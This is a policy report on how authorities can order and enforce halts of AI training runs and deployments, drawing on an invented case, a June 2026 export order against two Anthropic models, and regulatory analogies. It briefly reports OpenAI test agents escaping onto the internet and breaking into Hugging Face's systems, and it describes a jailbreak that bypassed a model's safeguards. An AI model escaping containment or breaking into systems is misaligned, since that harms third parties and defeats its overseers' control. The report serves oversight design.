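# Enforcing a halt on AI training or deployment when one body orders it and another polices it

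## What a halt order requires and who carries out each part

A halt order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop or suspend the training or use of an AI model. Regulators ground aircraft, suspend drilling and close chemical plants under comparable powers. The practice is new for AI, and three parties usually share the work: one body decides on the halt, another can enforce it, and a private company employs the engineers who can switch the machines off.

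### What there is to stop

A large AI model consists of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets these weights, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the performance of such runs, reports that Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. During one 54-day period, Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected failures, about one every three hours. Because the chips work in step, one broken chip can stop the whole run.

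Developers therefore save a copy of the run's state, called a checkpoint, at short intervals and restart from the latest one after a failure. *GoCkpt* (2025) reports that the team behind Google's PaLM model took a snapshot in memory every ten minutes. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a full save to under ten seconds, but on models of up to 40 billion parameters (weights), a tenth of the size of that Llama model.

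An order to stop a training run requires nothing technically unusual. Operators routinely stop and restart large runs, and a developer who argues that a sudden halt would destroy months of work has a weak case if it has saved checkpoints properly. Restarting is just as easy, which is a problem for a regulator.

Who can physically stop the run depends on who owns the machines. The developer's engineers can always end the job. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company can also close the account or disconnect the servers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed making cloud companies a regular part of AI regulation because they can refuse service to a customer and monitor some of what it does. From billing and basic technical data, they can probably tell large-scale training from other work and measure how much computation it has used. They cannot see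 what data a customer trains on unless the customer opens its code. The proposal is also less useful where the developer owns its data centres or has close ties to the company that does, because no independent company can then stop the run. The paper acknowledges that much of the most advanced work happens at or with the big cloud companies.

Once training ends, the weights are stored as a file, so there is no running process to switch off. An authority can forbid copying or running the file, and whoever holds it can delete it or restrict access to it, but deleting one copy leaves any others intact.

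Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and making the model available for use is called deployment. Most users reach a model through servers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can cut them off by stopping those servers from answering. A cloud company can do the same with servers it rents out. Agents are harder to halt because a program passes the model's outputs to tools that send messages, place orders or change files. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. The model's provider controls the model and the servers it runs on. The firm that deploys the agent controls the connections to its tools and, sometimes together with a cloud operator, the server that runs its program. A chip maker or regulator may control access to the processors, and a utility or data centre controls the electricity.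 Stopping the model doesn't cancel instructions it has already issued, and a halt at any of the six places doesn't reverse payments already made. If only one tool is closed, the program may try another.

Developers also use models internally before release, for testing or research. The developer can stop such a model, and so can the cloud company if the machines are rented. But customers can't tell whether it is running, and an outside authority may not know it exists. In July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents under internal test got out onto the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and by Perez's account OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents. During those days, even a regulator with full powers would not have known where to send an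 order.

### The eight steps and the bodies that hold them

Aviation offers a detailed model of a halt. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect at once and allowed aircraft already in the air to fly only to their next planned landing. The order stayed in force for twenty months, until the regulator had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez reads the episode as a sequence of detection, halt, investigation, fix, validation and conditional return, and finds no counterpart in AI governance. When several bodies share an AI halt, it is more useful to divide it into eight steps, because a different body may be responsible for each.

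| Step | What happens | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Someone finds a danger or a breach of the rules | Developer, outside evaluator, state testing institute, regulator |
| Decision | An authority judges that a halt is justified and sets its scope | Regulator, minister, court |
| Service | The order reaches the people who must act on it | Regulator, court officer, or a foreign authority if the firm is abroad |
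| Execution | Someone ends the job, closes the account or cuts the power | Developer, cloud company, data-centre owner |
| Verification | Someone other than the developer checks that the activity has stopped and stays stopped | Regulator's inspectors, cloud company, independent auditor |
| Penalty | An authority punishes disobedience | Court, prosecutor, or a regulator with power to fine |
| Review | An independent body hears the developer's objections | Court, appeal tribunal |
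| Lifting | An authority allows the work to resume, perhaps on conditions | Regulator, or the court if the court issued an order of its own |

The ordering body decides on the halt and issues the order. The enforcing body is the separate authority that compels obedience. It can be a court, a prosecutor, a police force, another agency or, across borders, another state. If the developer complies once served with the order, the enforcing body doesn't have to act. This happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company itself shut off both models for all customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026).

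A private company thus tends to carry out the halt, even where both public bodies are strong. Perez sees no harm in that as long as the law requires the company to keep the means of stopping ready and to use them when ordered. Often either the legal authority or the technical means is missing. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle, deepfakes and fraud mostly continued because nobody had clear legal authority to stop them, while for vehicles, robots and agents the technical means were mostly lacking. Press reports classified by language models are a rough measure, but it is plausible that authority and capacity fail separately, so fixing one would not fix the other.

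Verification is the step lawmakers most easily forget. The EU's AI Act requires companies and authorities to notify one another of risks and incidents in some detail, but Perez found nothing in it that requires anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

One reason to divide these powers is that they require different skills. People who can judge a model's test results are rarely the people a state trains and arms to enter buildings. The more important reason is distrust of concentrated power. A halt can ruin a company, and an authority that orders a halt, enforces it and hears the appeal against it has little to restrain it from error. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the suspension because the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that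 exploded. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The court's review did not save the companies, but without it the department would not have had to defend the breadth of its order in public.

### An invented case

The following case and the law that applies in it are invented. A developer called Halden rents 16,000 chips from a cloud company, Norvik, for a 60-day training run. The country's AI inspectorate may order a run to stop, but the order is not binding until a court backs it. The numbers in brackets mark the points where one body waits for another.

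On day 40 Halden tests a checkpoint and reports, as the law requires, that the half-trained model can break into well-defended computer networks. The inspectors want the test logs before they decide what to do, and Halden's lawyers take two days to release them (wait 1, in which the inspectorate waits for the developer). On day 43 the inspectorate decides that the run must stop. It serves the order on Halden that afternoon and sends Norvik a copy.

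Halden disputes the order and keeps the run going. Its engineers say that a human expert helped the model through the hardest part of the test and that rival models perform equally well. Norvik could stop the run within minutes by closing Halden's account, but the order does not bind Norvik, its contract makes it liable for damages if it cuts off a paying customer, and its managers want to see a judge's signature first (wait 2, when the inspectorate waits for the developer or the cloud company). The inspectorate applies to the court on day 45 and gets a hearing on day 48 (wait 3, when the inspectorate waits for the court). The judge, who has never seen a training log, hears an expert from each side and gives Halden 24 hours to comply.

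On day 49 Halden declares that it has complied. The chips are still drawing full power, which Halden explains by saying that they now serve an older product. The inspectorate has nobody inside the data centre to check this, so it asks Norvik for usage records (wait 4, the inspectorate for the cloud company). The records arrive the next day and suggest that the chips are being used for training. The inspectorate asks the police to act, but they will not enter a data centre on a regulator's letter alone, so they apply for a warrant (wait 5, the police for the court). On day 51 they enter the building with the warrant but don't know which machines to shut down. Cutting the power to the whole hall would also take down a hospital's booking system, so they wait for one of Norvik's engineers (wait 6, the police for the cloud company). She closes Halden's account from a laptop, and the run stops.

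The order arrived with 17 days of training left, and eight of them passed before anyone carried it out, so nearly half of the remaining work took place under a halt order. If the delay had lasted nine days longer, the model would have been finished. Delay therefore helps the developer more here than in most disputes with a regulator. A factory that wins a week in court gains a week of production, but a developer that wins enough weeks can complete the training the order was meant to stop.

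The last steps are even slower. A prosecutor asks for a fine, but the court postpones the decision until an appeal court has ruled on the order itself, so the penalty has to wait for the review (wait 7). Four months later, Halden has built new safeguards and the inspectorate is satisfied, but Halden may not resume until the judge lifts her order, so the developer and the inspectorate both have to wait for the court (wait 8).

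If the law required Halden to obey the inspectorate's order at once, the first hearing would no longer be legally necessary. This would not solve the problems of the missing usage records or the engineer with the laptop, and the police would probably still want their warrant if Halden refused.

### Halting training and halting deployment

Halden's latest checkpoint is still in storage when the police leave. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can resume the run in another data centre or another country. A halt order on training therefore has to cover the checkpoints as well as the computation, specifying who keeps them, whether anyone may copy or run them, and who checks. Once that is settled, a pause delays the developer, leaves it paying rent on idle chips and may lose it its lead over competitors, but the public loses nothing it already had.

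Deployment differs on that last point because people may depend on the model. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. According to Perez, the definition covered the training run, the model and all derivatives under the developer's control.

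Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, distinguish three capacities that a state might need: restricting training, restricting inference, and restricting post-training, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. They separate these because limits on new training runs do not affect a dangerous model that already exists, so the authority has to control where and how people run it. An order drafted for one activity can easily miss the others. Halden, for example, might lawfully use its day-51 checkpoint internally if the order only forbade training.

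While the weights stay on the developer's servers, a halt on deployment is as reversible as one on training, because the developer can stop the servers and start them again. But some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download, and thieves may obtain the weights of others. An order to the developer cannot stop copies that other people hold, and the shutdown in the Californian definition would have covered only what was "under the developer's control". Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly simple to shut down an AI system that is confined to data centres. They are unsure whether one that has spread across personal computers can be shut down, and the measures they list for further research include switching off parts of the electricity grid. A halt meant to keep a model from general use therefore has to take effect before the weights are released or stolen.

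## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals from two of its models on 12 June 2026. It took both models offline by that evening, and the one meant for general use returned on 1 July. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. The halt took effect much faster than in the invented Halden case, mainly because Anthropic obeyed the order before any court had reviewed it.

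### Three days from release to order

The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are versions of the same underlying system, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times beforehand and that nobody objected.

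The evidence against Fable 5 came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. Amazon's researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about another matter. According to Herrera and Nolan, they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

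The administration first tried persuasion. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying a Politico report, describes about 24 hours in which senior figures urged Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. According to David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). A source on the company's side told Herrera and Nolan that the warning was unexpected. The accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic had, but both describe an informal demand that the company did not meet before the government issued an order.

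The 90-minute deadline that many reports mention was set at this informal stage. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that the caller did not explain. Both models were still online when the deadline expired at 2.30 p.m. The written order reached the company at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later. The letter warned of criminal and civil penalties, whereas the phone call, as reported, cited no legal power.

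### What the letter required

The document was an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letter allowed Anthropic to serve foreigners once it had a licence, but it had none on 12 June, so the requirement worked as a ban.

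The letter's text was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions in it. One regulates exports for military intelligence in a fixed set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. The other allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The letter did not say what military-intelligence use the models might serve, yet it covered every foreign national, meaning anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. It applied to a customer in London as well as an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa.

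Lawyers disputed whether using a model over the internet is an export. US rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

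Commerce would likely reply that access eventually gives the technology away, because a rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay disputes this because the rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that laborious process doesn't count as a release, distillation probably doesn't either.

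Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, went further in a post that Gizmodo quoted, writing that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all" (an API lets other programs use a model). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The objections are weakest for Anthropic's own foreign staff, the smallest group the order affected, because giving someone the weights themselves probably is a release.

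The Commerce Department had few better tools. A Biden administration rule would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions powers reach some cloud services, but Congress has exempted "informational materials" from them, and a model's answers may qualify. The department instead used export control law in a way that Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented.

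### Why everyone lost access

The letter restricted foreigners' access to the models, but American citizens lost access too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says this happened because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Since a foreigner might have been using any American account, the only sure way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone, including the American security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find vulnerabilities in their own systems.

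Export law gives Commerce no obvious power over what an American citizen does with an American model in the United States. The letter still led to the removal of both models by evening. Officials had demanded a complete takedown by telephone at lunchtime, a few hours before the letter, so the result probably did not surprise them.

More time might have allowed a narrower halt. Two weeks later, when the government let selected American organisations back in, Anthropic could serve them without opening the model to anyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. If developers build such controls, the same order in future would leave American users connected. That would do less damage to customers, but it would make the halt less effective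 if the worry is that the model is unsafe in anyone's hands.

Customers had also used Fable 5 through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic later promised to "re-enable" access there, which suggests that it could cut off that access itself. No cloud company seems to have needed a separate order, so there was no stand-off like the one in the Halden case, where the cloud company waited for a judge's signature.

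### The dispute over the danger

The government feared that hostile actors could use the jailbreak to reach the system's hacking abilities. Anthropic objected on the evening of the order that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor software flaws that were already known. It wrote that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models for this reason would stop nearly all new releases.

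In its second statement, on 30 June, Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But all eight other models that Anthropic gave the same task, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had only asked what ordinary defenders would ask.

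An administration official responded that other models are less capable than Mythos and so pose no comparable threat. This argument has some merit, because a gap in a very capable model's safeguards might let through something serious even if the first thing to get through is trivial. Anthropic replied that this gap was narrow and led only to routine defensive work. Its case is detailed and has some outside support, but relies mostly on Anthropic's own tests. The government's letter contained no technical case against it.

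Officials also gave Anthropic's conduct as a reason for the order. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning had brought on the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. By this account, the order was partly punishment for refusing a request.

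Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad before the order. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic then added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part in the order. Nobody outside the government can tell how much the order was due to the jailbreak and how much to distrust of Anthropic, because Commerce had published no standard that a model must meet.

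Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned Commerce about the order in a letter of 18 June, Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests lay behind the decision and whether the department had judged other developers' models in the same way. They also asked whether it had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the Act requires before it controls an emerging technology. Their last questions were which criteria would lead the department to lift the order and who would decide.

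Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this order was none of those things. A company under a halt order has an obvious interest in criticizing it, but the House members' questions show how little the public could have learned from this order about when another might come.

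### How the models came back

By Sunday 14 June Anthropic's engineers were in Washington, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer can build these, so a halt that depended on them would never have been lifted.

The two sides settled for less. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. As a result, Fable 5 now turns away more harmless requests from programmers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI thought well of the old safeguards, which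 the department had found inadequate.

Mythos 5 came back first. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that adequate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners". More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 was the less protected version, but the government could check a list of a hundred or so organisations, which it could not do with the general public. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

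At the same time, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend staff and computing power for the tests, and quickly report serious jailbreaks. It presented these promises as an extension of its existing work with the government and did not call them conditions of the release. They still look like part of what Anthropic gave in return for the release, and they commit only Anthropic, whereas a statute would bind all AI companies.

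### Who held each step

| Step | In June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Amazon's researchers |
| Decision | The Commerce Secretary, after talks involving the White House and the Treasury |
| Service | A letter from Commerce to Anthropic |
| Execution | Anthropic |
| Verification | No reported outside check |
| Penalty | Commerce's export enforcement agents and the Justice Department, neither of which had to act |
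| Review | A federal court, which never ruled |
| Lifting | The Commerce Secretary, after tests by CAISI |

One department made the decision, served the order, tested the repair and lifted the halt, and its own agents would have investigated a refusal. Ordering and enforcing were divided only if a case became criminal and needed a prosecutor. This saved time, but it meant that before the models went offline, nobody outside the executive branch was in a position to ask whether the law allowed the halt.

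Cutting off customers seemed to need no verification, because millions of them could see that Fable 5 was gone. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and customers cannot see who uses a model inside the company. Neither Anthropic's statements nor the reports in Axios and Fortune mention an inspection, so the government apparently relied on Anthropic's word for that part of the order.

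The only known court challenge came from a customer, the American legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, which sued on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The suit would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies. A challenger can mainly bring constitutional claims or argue that the department exceeded its powers.

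The halt ended after 18 days, before a judge could rule on those arguments, so Commerce can use the same legal theory again. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that similar restrictions could recur, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### The penalties for refusing

Section 1760 of the Export Control Reform Act sets the penalties Lutnick alluded to in his letter. A wilful violation is a crime that carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also impose a civil penalty, without proving intent, of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The $300,000 figure is adjusted for inflation and stood at $374,474 in January 2025. Commerce can also revoke a company's licences and bar it from exporting.

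The bureau's enforcement agents investigate such cases and can conduct searches and make arrests. Commerce handles civil penalties in its own administrative proceedings, while the Justice Department brings criminal charges, which a court decides.

These sums apply to each violation. If Commerce had counted a thousand foreign users as a thousand violations, the fixed civil maximum would have been nearly $375 million. Anthropic could have afforded that, since investors had just valued it at $965 billion. It would have had more to fear from prison terms for its managers, a ban on exports, or an open fight with the government shortly before a stock market listing.

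Anthropic therefore had strong reasons to comply, and only it could take the models offline directly. A more defiant developer could have read the letter as Phillips-Robins did, kept its chatbot running and left Commerce to prove that a conversation is an export. Prosecutors would have had to show that the company knowingly broke a rule whose meaning export lawyers disputed, and the model could have stayed online for months in the meantime. The June case provides no evidence of how the government would have fared, because no agent, prosecutor or judge had to enforce the order.

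The order is also a poor guide to halting a training run. As published, it dealt with who may have access to two finished models. Anthropic kept training during the halt, producing the new filter that helped to end it. An export rule applies when something passes to a foreigner, so it probably wouldn't cover a training run staffed by Americans in an American data centre. Such a run would also have no customers to notice whether it had stopped.

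## How existing law divides ordering from enforcing

The Commerce Department's letter bound Anthropic as soon as it arrived, and a court could have reviewed it only afterwards. In older fields of regulation, some laws require the agency to go to a judge before anyone has to stop. Others leave the use of force to prosecutors and marshals, or direct the order at companies the offender depends on.

| Arrangement | Who acts, in order | When the activity must stop | Where it can stall |
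|---|---|---|---|
| The agency asks a court | Inspector, agency head, government lawyers, judge | When the judge signs an order | The agency never asks, or the judge is not persuaded |
| The order binds at once | Inspector, then prosecutor and court if the firm disobeys | On service, or at a later time the inspector sets | The firm carries on, and the trial comes years later |
| Another arm of government acts | Agency, prosecutor, judge, marshals | When marshals seize the goods or a judge grants an injunction | Prosecutors decline the case or put others first |
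| Intermediaries carry out the order | Court or regulator, then companies that serve the target | When those companies cut the service | A company refuses, or the target finds another route |

### The agency asks a court

An inspector from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, can warn workers and their employer that a trench is about to collapse but can't order anyone out. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* states that the agency has "no authority to order the closing of a worksite". Federal district courts have that power under the section of the Occupational Safety and Health Act that appears in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, but they can use it only when the Secretary of Labor petitions them. The danger must be one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before the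 agency's ordinary procedures could remove it.

The agency tries to inspect on the day a report arrives, or the next day at the latest. The inspector tells the employer about the danger and asks it to move the workers away. If the employer does so and removes the hazard, no court case follows, though the agency can still propose a penalty. If the employer refuses, the inspector asks the area director for permission to post a notice of alleged imminent danger and tells the workers that they may refuse to work there. The area director and the regional administrator then decide whether to consult the department's lawyers about a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one without hearing the employer, but only for up to five days.

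The manual sets no fixed number of days for the lawyers to do their part. If harm is likely before a judge can act, inspectors are to consult the area director about what to do. Inspectors can post a notice, but it does not compel anyone to act.

A judge's order can exempt people who must be present to shut a process down safely or to keep it capable of restarting. A court halting a training run could use similar wording to let engineers save a checkpoint.

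The procedure can also stall long before it reaches a judge. On 19 May 2020, workers at the Maid-Rite meatpacking plant in Pennsylvania sent OSHA an imminent-danger complaint, alleging that the company made them stand shoulder to shoulder on the production line during the Covid-19 pandemic. The agency treated the complaint as "non-formal" and began by exchanging documents with the company. It inspected the plant on 9 July, 51 days after the complaint, and warned the company the day before. It found no imminent danger, so it never asked for an order.

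The Act lets workers sue a Secretary who "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to go to court, and the Maid-Rite workers did so on 22 July. While the suit was pending, OSHA finished its ordinary proceedings without citing the company. The district court dismissed the suit in March 2021, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Doe I v. Eugene Scalia* (2023), holding that workers can sue only while the agency's own proceedings are open. An agency that doesn't want to act can therefore end such a suit by closing its proceedings. OSHA may have been right about the plant, and no court ruled on whether it was dangerous. But a regulator that took 51 days to inspect would miss most of a 60-day training run like Halden's.

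A court order has more force than a warning because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Court bans Mike Neri Sewer and Water Contractor from excavating work* (2015) reports that a federal appeals court barred an Illinois contractor from all trenching and construction after he repeatedly exposed workers to the danger of collapsing trenches. The court also let the department pursue him for $110,440 in penalties. Because the ban came in response to a record of defiance, the case is better evidence of how strong a court order can be than of how quickly one can be obtained.

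### The order binds at once

In Britain, an inspector from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace-safety regulator, can prohibit an activity without going to a judge. The inspector serves a prohibition notice on whoever controls an activity that carries a risk of serious personal injury. According to HSE's *Types of notice*, the inspector doesn't have to find a breach of the law, and the risk no longer has to be imminent. The notice can take effect immediately, and the inspector should delay it only if an abrupt stop would be more dangerous than carrying on for a while, for example halfway through an industrial process.

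A notice can also cover work that has already paused. After a major rail accident, a court accepted that an inspector could prohibit train services on a line where they were suspended and unlikely to resume soon. With a power like this, an AI regulator could bar a developer from restarting a training run it had stopped voluntarily.

The firm has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, according to Local Government Lawyer. As HSE's *Notice of appeal* explains, an appeal doesn't suspend a prohibition notice unless the tribunal decides it should. By contrast, an appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, the milder order to correct a breach by a set date. A firm under a prohibition notice therefore has to stop while it waits for a hearing, whereas Halden kept training while the inspectorate waited for one.

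Most firms seem to obey notices prohibiting work. In 2024–25 HSE issued about 1,200 of them and completed only 246 criminal prosecutions for all offences. Some breaches probably go undetected, but HSE could not run the system if it regularly had to take firms to court.

A firm that ignores the notice can still gain a lot of time. In May 2023 the fire service in Preston found people living in a former warehouse that builders were still converting into flats. It prohibited use of the building, and the residents had to leave. An HSE inspector then found no fire detection or means of raising the alarm, and served a notice stopping all further work. Inspectors returned in June and November and found that construction had continued. HSE's *Construction firm fined for ignoring fire safety during works* reports that magistrates convicted the company, Glovers Court Ltd, on 26 June 2025 and fined it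 £165,000. The company has since gone into liquidation.

HSE brings its own prosecutions, so a reluctant partner agency does not explain the two-year delay. The notice made the work illegal immediately but placed no one at the site to stop it. An individual who breaches a notice can face up to two years in prison, which is a stronger threat than fining a company with no money, but this also requires a trial.

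Many safety regulators, including the US aviation regulator that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, can issue directly binding orders. EU law on major chemical hazards goes further. Perez points out that it obliges national authorities to prohibit a plant from operating once they find that its safety measures are seriously deficient.

HSE can serve notices on British government bodies, but the notices have no legal force. A body that disagrees can complain to the inspector's manager and finally to HSE's chief executive. If an AI law worked the same way, a defence ministry could lawfully continue a training run that the regulator had told it to stop.

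US air-pollution law lets the regulator issue a binding order itself, but sets a deadline for going to court to keep it in force. Under section 303 of the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can sue to stop pollution that presents an imminent and substantial danger to health. If suing in time is not practicable, the EPA can issue an order that takes effect at once and lasts up to 60 days. It must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. If it sues within the 60 days, the order stays in force for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

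The EPA used this power on 14 May 2021 against the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had showered nearby homes with oil droplets. The refinery had paused two days earlier, and the order prevented it from restarting. The Justice Department sued on 12 July, a day before the sixty days ran out, and filed an agreement with the company, which entered bankruptcy the same day.

This hybrid would suit a training run better than a pure court procedure or an open-ended order. The run would stop while the judge studied the evidence, so the developer would no longer benefit from delay. The halt would lapse unless the regulator went to court, so the regulator could not leave its case untested for long. Sixty days is still a long time to keep thousands of rented chips idle on one agency's judgment.

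### Another arm of government acts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether foods, medicines and medical devices are lawful to sell, but it relies on the Justice Department to take a case to court. Under section 304 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA staff collect the evidence for a seizure and refer the case. A federal prosecutor then files a complaint against the goods themselves, as in the 1916 Supreme Court case *United States v. Forty Barrels and Twenty Kegs of Coca-Cola*. The court issues a warrant, and US Marshals, who carry out federal court orders, seize the goods.

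The owner can contest the seizure. If the owner loses, the court can have the goods destroyed or let the owner post a bond and correct them under the FDA's supervision. To stop a factory and not just a shipment, the Justice Department asks the court for an injunction.

Congress has covered part of the wait for court action by letting FDA officials detain suspect food, drugs and devices on their own authority. They can hold the goods in place for 20 days, or 30 if they need the time to prepare a court case. After that, the FDA depends on prosecutors, who may be busy with other work or doubt the FDA's case.

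In October 2022 the Justice Department sought injunctions against six e-cigarette makers that had never obtained the FDA's permission to sell their products. The FDA had warned all six in writing, and they had kept selling. These were the first suits of this kind, although the application deadline had passed two years earlier. Prosecutors were responsible for only part of the delay, because the FDA had also taken a long time to work through millions of applications.

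Criminal charges against Anthropic would have depended on the Justice Department in the same way. That dependence protects a developer from a rash order, because a second group of government lawyers has to believe in the case. It also means a regulator can be right about the danger and still fail to stop the activity.

Seizure works less well on model weights than on things that exist in one place, because weights are easy to copy. Seizing the chips would stop a training run more reliably, but in a rented data centre they belong to the cloud company and may be serving other customers.

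### Intermediaries carry out the order

On 30 August 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered the suspension of X, Elon Musk's social network, in Brazil. X had refused to block accounts the court had listed, closed its Brazilian office and missed a 24-hour deadline to name a legal representative. The court could fine the company but had no local managers to hold responsible, so Moraes turned to companies that did operate in Brazil. He gave the telecoms regulator, Anatel, 24 hours to have X blocked, and Anatel notified more than 20,000 internet providers. Most users soon lost access. A panel of five judges, including Moraes, upheld the order on 2 September.

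One provider, the satellite internet service Starlink, which Musk also controls, told Anatel that it would not block X until the court unfroze Starlink's bank accounts. It dropped its refusal on 3 September, after an Anatel official said publicly that it could lose its licence. On 18 September many users could reach X again because its traffic had begun to pass through Cloudflare, which also carries traffic for many other websites. Providers could not block X's new addresses without blocking some of those sites too. X called the change inadvertent. Cloudflare helped Anatel separate X's traffic from the rest, and the block resumed.

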